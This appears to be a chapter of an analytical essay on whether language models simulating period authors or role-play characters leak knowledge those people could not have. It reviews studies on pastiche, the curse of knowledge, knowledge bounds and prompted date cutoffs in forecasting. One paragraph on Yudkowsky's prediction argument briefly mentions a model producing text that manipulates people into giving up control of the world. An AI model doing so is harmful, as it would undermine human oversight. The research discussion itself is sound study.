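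### A correct prediction of the wrong author

So far we have treated the doctor as the author the model learned to predict. But a prompt may also fit modern writers, and the model's output is then a mixture of what each possible author would write, weighted by how likely that author is given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt opens a letter from a doctor in 1890, and 90% of documents that open this way are modern pastiche. Suppose also that 30% of the pastiches contain an anachronism and none of the genuine letters do. The probability of an anachronism is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0, or 27%. A perfectly calibrated predictor, whose probabilities match how often things happen, will therefore produce anachronisms in 27% of its letters. More training on the same documents won't lower this rate, because a model that produced fewer anachronisms would be a worse predictor of those documents.

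The 90% figure can hold even if genuine letters are more common than pastiche. Suppose they outnumber it ten to one. A real doctor seldom begins by explaining that he is a doctor and that the year is 1890, since his reader knows both. If a modern writer is 90 times as likely to begin that way, the odds of pastiche rise from 1:10 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. Describing the doctor more fully could therefore make a modern author more likely. The argument that a demanding enough request leads a model to predict a superintelligence also relies on this rule, Bayes' rule.

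The model revises these odds as it writes. If the letter contains no anachronisms, the probability of pastiche falls only from 90% to 86%, because most pastiche has none either. If the letter mentions penicillin, discovered in 1928, the probability rises to 100%. From then on, the model is predicting someone who makes such mistakes, so further mistakes become more likely. Such leaks should therefore tend to cluster in the same letters.

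The same arithmetic applies to skill. If real doctors would calculate the size of a fair trial in 2% of these letters, and modern writers would portray them doing it in 20%, the model should do it in about 18%. It can't do it more often than the most skilled group of authors in the mixture. So the model's capability is still bounded, but the bound depends on every author the prompt could suggest. The distance between a perfect predictor of this mixture and the real doctor is at least 27% and could be as much as 90%.

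Recent models tend to write like modern writers of period fiction. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested models on 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They describe the models' attempts to simulate the past as "perceptible as pastiche". When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for text from a particular year, its style was usually accurate to within about four years. But the models exaggerated features of the period that now seem quaint, adding "thee" and "thou" where they didn't belong and making female characters too pious. A model that predicts how modern imitators write would make these mistakes, but so would one that simulates the right author and overdoes the style.

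### Two explanations of a leak

A model could also leak after correctly identifying the author, because it fails to set its own knowledge aside. This is the curse of knowledge. Let w be the probability that the model gives to a modern author, r the rate at which modern authors leak, and s the rate at which the model leaks when it is predicting a genuine period author. Then

leak rate = w × r + (1 − w) × s

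In the pastiche example, w is 90%, r is 30% and s is 0, so the leak rate is 27%. A model that assigns 100% probability to the writer being a real doctor would have the same leak rate if it failed to suppress its extra knowledge in 27% of letters.

Making w very small separates the two. If better evidence about the author lowers w to 1%, the leak rate falls to 0.3% when s is 0, but is still about 20% when s is 20%. Better prompts can therefore remove leaks that come from predicting a modern author, but they can't help a model that has already identified the right author. Better prediction doesn't remove pastiche that the model predicts correctly, but it should reduce the curse of knowledge, although the training loss rewards this only slightly.

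A model can recognize that a character doesn't know something and still reveal it when playing that character. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, characters overheard speech in a language they didn't understand, and a companion then asked them about it. When asked out of character, ten of 11 models recognized in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand the speech. Yet when they played the character, they often repeated what the speakers had said. In one experiment, the rate at which replies contained the hidden fact exceeded the rate expected from guessing by 82 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 87 for speech the character couldn't hear. The differences were 76 and 81 points when the models wrote the same line in the role of the scene's author.

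The study suggests that models may have learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters failed to notice. The leaks would then come partly from predicting the wrong author. But a competent novelist who tells the reader what the Spanish speakers said wouldn't usually let a character who knows no Spanish repeat it. Rates this high look more like a failure to keep knowledge separate, though only a comparison with real fiction could show which explanation is right.

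Models can also recognise period writing better than they can produce it. Underwood and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models their own poor answers alongside authentic ones from the period, and the models picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. They evidently had information about the period that they didn't use when writing. This result fits either explanation, since a model that can recognise pastiche may still predict it.

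### Tests that could separate them

Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling training documents with their dates and web addresses. If developers inserted these labels as tags at random points in the text, a user could open a tag partway through a generated letter and see which date the model fills in. The date would show directly whether the model is predicting a letter from 1890 or a modern imitation of one. The user could also supply a tag for a medical journal of 1890. If modern knowledge then stops leaking into the letter, the model had probably been predicting a modern author. If the leaks continue even though the model now treats the letter as written in 1890, it is failing to exclude what it learned from later texts.

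Such labels can steer a model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing web addresses before documents during most of training and leaving them out at the end. Adding a suitable real or invented address to a prompt could then change how the model wrote. Scrambled addresses also worked as labels, which suggests that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

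*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels are worse at inferring the hidden source of a text from a short prompt. Removing the label from such a model's prompt could therefore create confusion about the author that an ordinary model would not have. A fair comparison of labelled and unlabelled prompts would also include a model trained without labels.

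Researchers can instead use base models, which have had no post-training. An assistant may insert later facts because its developers rewarded accurate answers, a cause that neither explanation covers. With a base model, researchers can also measure the probability of an authentic sentence and of an anachronistic one without waiting for either to appear in a sample.

Underwood and colleagues (2026) measured this for several models. Talkie-1930, which was trained only on text from the period, gave the authentic answer the highest probability in 39.5% of questions that asked for missing text, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web text. Some models trained mostly on modern text did worse than random guessing because they assigned modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic text. This may be because the prompts described the source like a modern exam question,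 which would suggest a modern author. But a model that inferred the right author and got the style wrong would also get these questions wrong.

A third approach is to begin with a real page from the period, preferably an obscure one that the model hasn't memorised. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, along with the date, and asked it to continue them. Another model, trained to date texts by their style, most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century. It placed those of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on text from the period, in the early twentieth. Giving GPT-4o 20 authentic examples instead of one didn't bring its continuations any closer to the period.

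Twenty genuine passages should have made a modern author much less likely, so this result seems to count against the pastiche explanation. But GPT-4o has been through post-training, and it was given instructions for an assistant, which no author in 1913 would have received. The experiment also measured style, not knowledge. A base model that continued a genuine letter without instructions would give much better evidence, especially if researchers checked its medical judgements against those of the time.

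### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting human text is harder than being human. He was answering the claim that a system trained to imitate people could never become more intelligent than they are.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Someone writing the list can pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A model that reads from left to right gets 10403 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known method could factor the product in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while the model has to predict the results without running it.

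Yudkowsky similarly argued that a good predictor has to know which errors a person tends to make, even though the person can make them without knowing they are errors. He compared the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, without being as prone to error herself.

A critic in the online discussion agreed that human ability doesn't limit how good prediction can get, but rejected the comparison between predicting text and being human. Human brains also predict what their senses will report, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson had to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. The critic argued that the two tasks can be compared only at some level of performance, and that even then people can't predict web text as well as GPT-4,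 while GPT-4 can't do everything a person does.

The critic's more important objection was that we can infer little from a task's demands about what a system with limited resources will learn. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. A model would waste its limited capacity by trying to predict random slips. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the reasoning that led to them, in which case the model would think somewhat as the person does. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human isn't enough to do the model's task, and that training to predict people doesn't stop a model from surpassing them. The critic accepted that conclusion but still thought the original argument for it was flawed.

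So the argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling on the model's ability, but doesn't show how far above human level any particular model will get. It also doesn't settle how much of that ability will appear in the model's samples. Even if a model understands the dispute over Koch's remedy better than any doctor of 1890 did, each letter it writes might contain only one doctor's opinion, including his usual mistakes. Another commenter noted that if no human author would write a text that manipulates people into giving up control of the world, then producing one would be a prediction error. A third replied that this assumes training has produced a system that only predicts.

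Even when a model predicts perfectly, its samples can show more than human ability. Suppose a user starts a list like Yudkowsky's with a huge number that nobody has factored. A perfect predictor would continue with the correct primes, because lists of this kind contain correct primes. The total variation bound still holds, since the people who wrote such lists also put the correct primes after the product. But they chose the primes first, and the user has only the product. The bound compares the model with people who already had the answer, so it doesn't limit what the model can work out for someone who lacks it.

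The sampling method can also widen the gap between a model and the people whose writing it learned from. The bound applies when software draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Low-temperature sampling instead favours the most likely tokens, and in chess it has let a model play better than the players it learned from.

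## Experiments with facts the simulated person could not know

To find out whether a simulated author used a fact, a researcher needs to know what the author would have written without it. This is hard to establish for a simulated doctor in 1890, but in an invented scene the researcher can change only the hidden fact and see whether the reply changes.

### Twin scenes

Xiao Zhang's *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* uses 480 short scenes, each containing a fact the character could not know. Each scene has a twin that differs only in that fact. In one scene, a volunteer, Mira Sen, is near a colleague, Alex, who says that the glove is in the church. The scene description given to the model marks this speech as inaudible to Mira. In the twin, Alex instead says that the broom is in the stairwell, again inaudibly to Mira. A companion then asks what Mira knows about the item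 and its location.

Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-9B had Mira reply that Alex had mentioned the glove in the church. In the twin scenario, it had Mira report the broom in the stairwell. When Zhang asked the model separately whether Mira had heard Alex, it correctly answered no both times.

Zhang measures leakage by what he calls net use:

net use = share of replies naming their own scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

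A reply counts as naming a fact if it mentions either the object or the place. Suppose the model ignores what Alex said and has Mira guess "the church" in 5% of replies to each version. These guesses count towards net use in the first scene and against it in the twin, so they cancel out. Net use reaches 100 percentage points only if every reply names its own scene's fact and none names the other's.

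In the main experiment, the companion didn't always ask directly what the speakers had said. Averaged over all questions and 11 models with publicly available weights, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the characters didn't know and 72 for English speech they couldn't hear. Under a stricter rule that required both the object and the place, the figures were 48 and 55. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies contained the relevant words.

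Models leaked just as often in scenes where they correctly answered that the character couldn't understand the speech, with net use at 68 points. Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the label for inaudible speech, which may explain some of their leaks. But one character said it couldn't understand a word, then added that the speakers had said something about the parking lot.

These are explicit leaks, but the hidden facts also affected what characters did. In a second experiment, four models chose which of two places a character should search. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other changed how often the models chose a given place by 49 to 63 points, depending on whether the fact came from unheard speech, foreign speech, an unseen action or a private message. This leakage is implicit, since a character who goes straight to the right place without giving a reason may have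 guessed.

The human curse of knowledge appears to be much weaker. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, told participants about a girl who leaves her violin in a box and whose sister moves it while she is away. In the largest of their seven experiments, participants who knew the violin was now in the red box gave a 22% chance that the girl would look there first. Those who knew only that it had moved gave 17%. Over all seven experiments, the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original estimate. Predicting where someone will look is a different task from speaking as them, and Zhang didn't test people on his scenes. Still, human actors would probably repeat speech their characters hadn't heard far less often than these models did.

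### Size, reasoning and instructions

A larger model isn't necessarily better at this. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, net use for speech in an unknown language rose from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 in one with 9 billion. In Google's Gemma 4 family, it rose from 13 points in the smallest model to 70 in one with 12 billion parameters, then fell to 46 in the largest. The smallest models may leak less because they use less of what is in the scene. If so, their low scores don't show that they respect the character's limits.

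Reasoning before replying also helped little. It changed average net use by less than a point for speech in an unknown language and lowered it by 8.5 points for unheard speech. Almost all of that drop came from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 63 to 89 for speech in an unknown language. Its reasoning sometimes included the fact that the character didn't know the language, but its reply still used the content.

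Zhang also tried adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Net use fell by about 20 points, from over 80, but the models also became less likely to repeat things the character was allowed to know. An instruction can therefore reduce leakage partly by making a character say less. To check for this, Zhang ran versions of each scene in which the character could hear and understand the speech.

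### Boundaries that depend on the format

Five of the six proprietary models in the study rarely leaked. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They used permitted facts in about 99% of replies, so they weren't just refusing to talk. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, and 36 when the character was explicitly labeled as not having understood. With more reasoning, the first figure fell to 3.

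However, a low rate in one format didn't always carry over to another. Zhang had written two sets of prompts about unheard speech, and Gemma-4-31B leaked heavily in one but hardly at all in the other. To find out why, he started with the prompts that worked and swapped in the others' scene data layout, character description, general instructions and question wording. The speech was inaudible to the character in every version. The table gives net use in percentage points for some of the models.

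| Model | Original format | New layout only | New character description only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 98 | 86 | 94 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 61 | 1 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 19 | 68 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

Gemma-4-31B was sensitive to the layout and Qwen3.8-27B to the character description. In a new set of scenes, the same changes raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 96 and Qwen's from 6 to 72. Neither change alone affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all four together did. Testing these models one feature at a time could therefore miss a combination that causes leaks.

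Phi-4 revealed facts the simulated person could not know in every format, so as far as these tests show, it can't keep such facts out. Gemma-4-31B can, but only in some formats. GPT-6 Sol kept them out in all the formats Zhang tried. A test in a single format could therefore put Gemma-4-31B in the same class as either of the other models.

It is hard to show that a model can't do something. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't reliably use it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked what a character knew or believed, then what the character would do. The model answered the first question correctly 99.4% of the time and the second 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Adding a reminder of the character's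 state of mind to the prompt raised the second figure to 63.2%, so the model was better able to apply what it knew than its first score suggested. Phi-4 might likewise keep the boundary with some prompt that nobody has tried. Saxena and colleagues note that a model may still have an ability even if it keeps failing after several attempts to fix the problem.

A model that leaks in every format provides no knowledge bound, but almost any test will reveal this. A model that leaks only in some formats could pass a test and then leak when a user describes the simulated author differently. Format also affects performance on tasks without hidden facts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier research in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters altered some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. More capable models tended to be less sensitive to format, but were still affected.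 The results for GPT-6 Sol are encouraging, but they come from single runs on short scenes with one secret each.

### Facts stored in the model

In Zhang's scenes, the secret was in the prompt, so a user who knew what the character could perceive could have left the secret out. But a model's knowledge that Koch's remedy failed is stored in its weights, so editing the prompt doesn't remove it.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could hold back stored facts when playing 40 real and fictional characters. For example, they asked a model playing Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, they asked who had taught her chess and offered five answers, one of which was that he couldn't answer. GPT-4o recognised the character's limits 91% of the time but declined to answer only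 19%. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 87% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% and 64%.

The newer models did much better with facts from the wrong period than with people from outside the character's world. When Han and colleagues asked historical characters about modern things such as smartphones, GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but still broke it in under 5% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in under 7%. For questions like the one about Beth Harmon, the rates were 88% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o's rates were high for both kinds of question, at 65% for modern things and 78% for people from outside the character's world. Some of these errors may be due to the prompt, which instructed the models to select "the correct answer" as well as to answer as the character would.

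The format also affected how often GPT-4o declined to answer. It declined 81% of the time, instead of 10%, when it first had to state in the same conversation whether the character knew the person in the question. Han and colleagues caution that it may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no". Either way, refusing to say what happens when a smartphone battery dies shows only that the model can avoid leaking knowledge explicitly, and it might still do so implicitly.

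### Ratings of things a person has never heard of

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this implicit kind of leakage by asking models to answer surveys as people who knew little about a subject. The questions concerned obscure but real food supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk.

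The invented name serves the same purpose as Zhang's twin scene. A rating has no correct answer, so a score of 4 out of 7 for psyllium husk is not enough to show whether the model used facts the simulated person lacks. The model has no stored facts about psyllyer humb. If the simulated person has heard of neither, and the two names suggest the same things, the average ratings should be equal. Lee and colleagues generated 1,158 candidate names and, to avoid twins that resembled something real, discarded the 697 that at least one of the models under test claimed to recognise. From the rest, they found twins for 178 real items, 88 with a favourable record and 90 with an unfavourable one.

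In the main experiment, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. Lee and colleagues checked separately whether simulated people would claim to know 24 real items anyway. Two models answered 96 questions each and never made that claim. Yet with the same kind of prompt, five models from OpenAI and Google rated favourable real items 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference for individual models ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins.

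Simulated people who deny knowing an item still rate it differently from an invented one. This suggests that the model's knowledge leaks implicitly into the ratings, which asking the simulated people what they know wouldn't reveal.

Most of the model's knowledge stayed out of the ratings. In a version that relied on the person's background instead of stating that they hadn't heard of the item, favourable real items averaged 3.89 and their twins 3.37. A simulated expert, who was free to use the model's knowledge, gave the real items 5.51. On this rough comparison, the rating from the person who was supposed to know little was about a quarter of the way from the twins' rating to the expert's.

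For items with an unfavourable record, the average difference was only 0.08 points, but this average combines two opposite effects. For household chemicals, simulated people rated the safety of the real items 0.57 points below that of their invented twins. For brands, they rated their likelihood of buying from real companies with bad records 0.63 points above that for invented ones.

Lee and colleagues explain this with two components. A real name may seem familiar, which raises the rating whatever the item's record, while the content of the record raises or lowers it. Let d₊ be the average difference between real items and twins for favourable items, and d₋ the same for unfavourable ones. If familiarity adds equally to both, and good and bad records have equal and opposite effects, then

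familiarity = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

content = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

For brands, d₊ is 0.51 and d₋ is 0.63, so familiarity accounts for 0.57 points and content for −0.06. For household chemicals, d₊ is 0.29 and d₋ is −0.57, so familiarity accounts for −0.14 and content for 0.43. On this reading, the model's answers reveal that a brand exists and that a chemical is dangerous. Both would break a knowledge bound, but the second seems more serious for anyone who wants a simulated doctor's honest opinion of a remedy. The explanation is tentative because Lee and colleagues grouped the items by type of question only after seeing the overall result, and because the groups also differ in subject.

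A more basic doubt is whether the twins match the real items closely enough. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk could still guess from the word "husk" that it comes from a plant, but "Humb" gives no such clue. The names also differed somewhat in token count, by more than Lee and colleagues had aimed for. When the models rated the invented names without simulating a person, twins of favourable items scored 0.79 points higher than twins of unfavourable ones. The invented names evidently suggested something good or bad, so part of the 0.32 could come from the names rather than from stored facts about the items.

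A truly ignorant person might respond to names in the same way. Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked students to rate the harmfulness of invented food additives. The students rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than those with easy names, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.1 in another. Both differences are larger than the one in the models' ratings. But these experiments had only 20 and 15 participants, and a later paper, *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, reproduced the effect with new names only when the harder names were also longer.

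Lee and colleagues didn't ask any people to rate their items. If people who had never heard of psyllium husk also rated it 0.32 points above psyllyer humb, the simulated people would be behaving realistically and there would be no leakage. If they rated the two equally, the whole difference would be leakage. The experiment is good evidence that telling a model to be ignorant doesn't make it treat real and invented things alike. Leakage is the most natural explanation, but its true size could be smaller or larger than 0.32 points.

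### Assistants and pure predictors

Zhang and Lee and colleagues tested models that had gone through post-training, which may have made some of the leaks more likely. Kang and colleagues compared such models with pure predictors in a travel-planning task, in which each simulated traveller had a list of private preferences. Real people expressed 0.9 preferences per message, pure predictors 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. When the travel assistant asked how one simulated traveller was doing, a post-trained model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Models that tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt would do badly on Zhang's scenes, and a pure predictor might do better.

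There is less reason to expect an improvement with stored facts. Kang and colleagues say that pure predictors and post-trained models both struggle to "unknow" what they learned in training, but they did not measure this.

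## Experiments telling a model to ignore events after a date

The simplest way to try to make a model ignore events after a date is to tell it to, which is called a prompted cutoff. Most researchers who have tested such instructions wanted to measure how well models forecast. Checking predictions about the future can take years, so they would prefer to ask about past events, but a model may already have read how those turned out. Economists call the resulting error look-ahead bias. If an instruction removed it, that would also suggest that a model could be told to write as a doctor of 1890 without hindsight.

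### Direct facts and their consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two instructions to ignore events after a date on OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. One told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year, and that it should assume it had never learned anything after that date, however obvious it seemed.

The instructions worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about facts that had changed, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. They worked about 70% of the time on words that had gained new meanings, such as "TikTok", which a model with a cutoff around 2010 should define as the sound of a clock. But they worked only 19.2% of the time on 689 questions where a later event mattered only through its effects.

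One of these questions is when Tokyo will hold the Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The organisers had scheduled the games for 2020, which also fits the four-year cycle, so someone in 2018 would say 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model that refuses to discuss COVID-19 "in 2018" could still answer 2021. To answer correctly, the model has to identify that the 2021 date depends on an event after the cutoff, and then infer what people expected before that event.

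Asking a simulated doctor in December 1890 whether Koch's remedy has failed is similar to the direct questions, while asking him whether a patient should travel to Berlin is similar to the question about the Olympics. The Berlin question is also harder to check, because doctors at the time disagreed and no single answer is correct.

Gao and colleagues counted a success on the factual and causal questions whenever the instruction changed the model's answer. They describe two answer options, in which case any change away from the modern answer is a change to the right one. But they had the causal questions written with four options, two of them wrong at any date, so a switch to a wrong answer would also count as a success. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time with two options and 75% with four, so a rate of 19.2% means that the models usually kept giving the modern answer.

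For word meanings, the model succeeded if its new definition was closer to the word's old meaning than its first definition had been. Random rewording would achieve this about half the time, so the 70% success rate is only about 20 percentage points above chance.

### Simulated and true ignorance

If telling a model to ignore events after a date works, a model that pretends not to know an outcome should forecast no better than one that really doesn't know it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An earlier set of 201 questions was meant to resolve before any model's training data ended, and a later set of 276 was meant to resolve after every model's training data ended. For both sets, the researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

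They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an event that happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder to suppress.

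To check whether the later questions were just harder, Li and colleagues looked up how Metaculus users had forecast in the first two weeks after each question opened. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. For comparison, they report average model scores of 0.11 and 0.24, a difference of 0.13, and label the first as simulated ignorance. That label appears to be a mistake, because elsewhere they put the gap for models given the instruction between 0.064 and 0.097, so a gap of 0.13 fits models without it. The fair comparison is between 0.011 for people and about 0.07 for instructed models, which is roughly half the 0.13 reported. Difficulty still explains little of this smaller gap.

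The human scores can't rule out the possibility that the later questions were harder for the model because they were further in the future. Counting from January 2023, the earlier questions were at most about 15 months away, and most of the later ones were at least two years away. Even a model that perfectly followed the instruction to ignore later events should do worse at the longer distance. The Metaculus users forecast each question when it opened, so their scores don't reflect this difference.

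A comparison of two models avoids both difficulties. For questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had training data from the period, while GPT-5.1's data ended in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't simply the better forecaster. Li and colleagues also found that each model's errors jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These comparisons involve only two models, but they are the study's best evidence that the instruction fails.

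If models leak on both sets of questions, the gap captures only the difference, so it may understate the leakage. A model that doesn't know how a question from 2025 turned out still knows much of what happened in 2023 and 2024, which the instruction also told it to ignore. One of the study's examples of true ignorance is a forecast by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Its reasoning cites a report from 25 November 2024, almost two years after the date set by the instruction.

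### How far a forecast has to move

A Brier gap of 0.07 can be hard to picture. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe leakage as a pull towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here H is the forecast the model would make honestly, Y is the outcome, and w is how far the leaked knowledge moves the forecast, from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model gives the outcome with certainty). The remaining error is (1 − w)(H − Y), so the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value. The share of the error that leakage removes is therefore

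1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the truth removes 75% of its squared error. For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.36. Raising the forecast to 70% lowers that to 0.09.

Applying this formula to Li and colleagues' averages gives a rough estimate of the instruction's effect. Suppose an honest forecaster would score 0.24 on the earlier questions, and leakage moves every forecast the same fraction of the way to the truth. The score of 0.11 without the instruction then implies a move of about a third of the way, and the score of 0.17 with it implies about a sixth. A move of a sixth turns an honest forecast of 40% into 50% for an event that happened. A single forecast of 50% would not look suspicious, but shifts of this size would clearly improve the average score over hundreds of questions.

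Zhang and Stadie also measured how little text it takes to cause this. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on 95 million tokens that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both, except that the reports stated the outcomes for the first copy and omitted them for the second. A single report per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The first copy had no advantage on questions without reports. The formula predicted most of the results well but overestimated leakage on the hardest questions.

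### Clean reasoning with leaked forecasts

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal leakage. Li and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step under the cutoff instruction, then had GPT-4o check the reasoning on the earlier questions for anything from after the cutoff. GPT-4o found nothing in 98.8% of the reasoning from models that Li and colleagues classed as reasoning models, and in 98.2% of the reasoning from the rest. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. The average gaps in Brier score were still 0.097 for the reasoning models and 0.067 for the rest.

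In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested a starting estimate of 10–20%, and gave a probability of 4%. There was no ceasefire. The reasoning mentions nothing from after the cutoff, and a sceptical person could have made the same forecast without knowing the outcome. The evidence of leakage comes from the models' scores on the whole set of questions, which are better than this kind of reasoning achieves when the outcome is unknown.

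Some leaks were easier to see. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% because Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the accession, which they did that year. But a check that catches such cases can't show that the remaining forecasts are free of leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's explanation into separate claims, works out when each became known, and estimates how much each contributed to the prediction. This is more informative than counting forbidden facts, but it has the same limitation, because it can't measure the influence of a fact that the explanation leaves out.

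In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) looked for this hidden influence by changing only the date in a prompt. They told models to ignore everything after May 2002 except the figures in the prompt. The first prompt set the date as May 2005, gave the American interest rate, growth and inflation at the time, and asked for the interest rate a year later. The second gave the same figures and cutoff but set the date as February 2030. If a model really ignored everything after May 2002, the real date shouldn't help it, and the two sets of forecasts should match.

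Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models they tried, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed. In one sample response, Kimi-K2 cited the rate rises of 1994 and 1999 and forecast that the Federal Reserve would add a quarter of a point at each of its next eight meetings, reaching 5% by May 2006. The rate did reach 5% that month, after eight such rises. Apart from the figures in the prompt, the argument uses nothing from after 2002. This forecast could be a lucky guess, but the test suggests that the models' forecasts weren't just luck.

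A model could also fail this test because the year 2030 affects it in some other way, and Eliseev and Seleznev mention science fiction as a possible source. To check, they moved the cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed less than they did between real and fake dates, with some exceptions. The models may also have confused the cutoff with the forecast date, which was three years later. All three also failed when the two dates were the same, but that version of the test can't distinguish hindsight from legitimate knowledge of the period.

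### Short reminders and longer reasoning

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Gao and colleagues' instruction by having the model write a sentence or two before answering. In one version, the model restates its cutoff, and in another, it recalls relevant facts with their dates. They compared these versions with two common ways of eliciting longer reasoning. On the causal questions, they reported how often the model chose the answer that was correct as of the cutoff, which is stricter than counting any changed answer.

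| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Reason step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Make a plan, then follow it | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| Restate the cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Recall facts with dates | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Restate the cutoff, then recall facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

A question about YouTube suggests why longer reasoning can hurt performance. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2004 was asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program. When it reasoned step by step, it wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and began the programme in 2007, then answered 2007. When it restated its cutoff before answering, it chose "never launched", which counted as correct. But someone in 2004 wouldn't have said that either, because they wouldn't have heard of YouTube.

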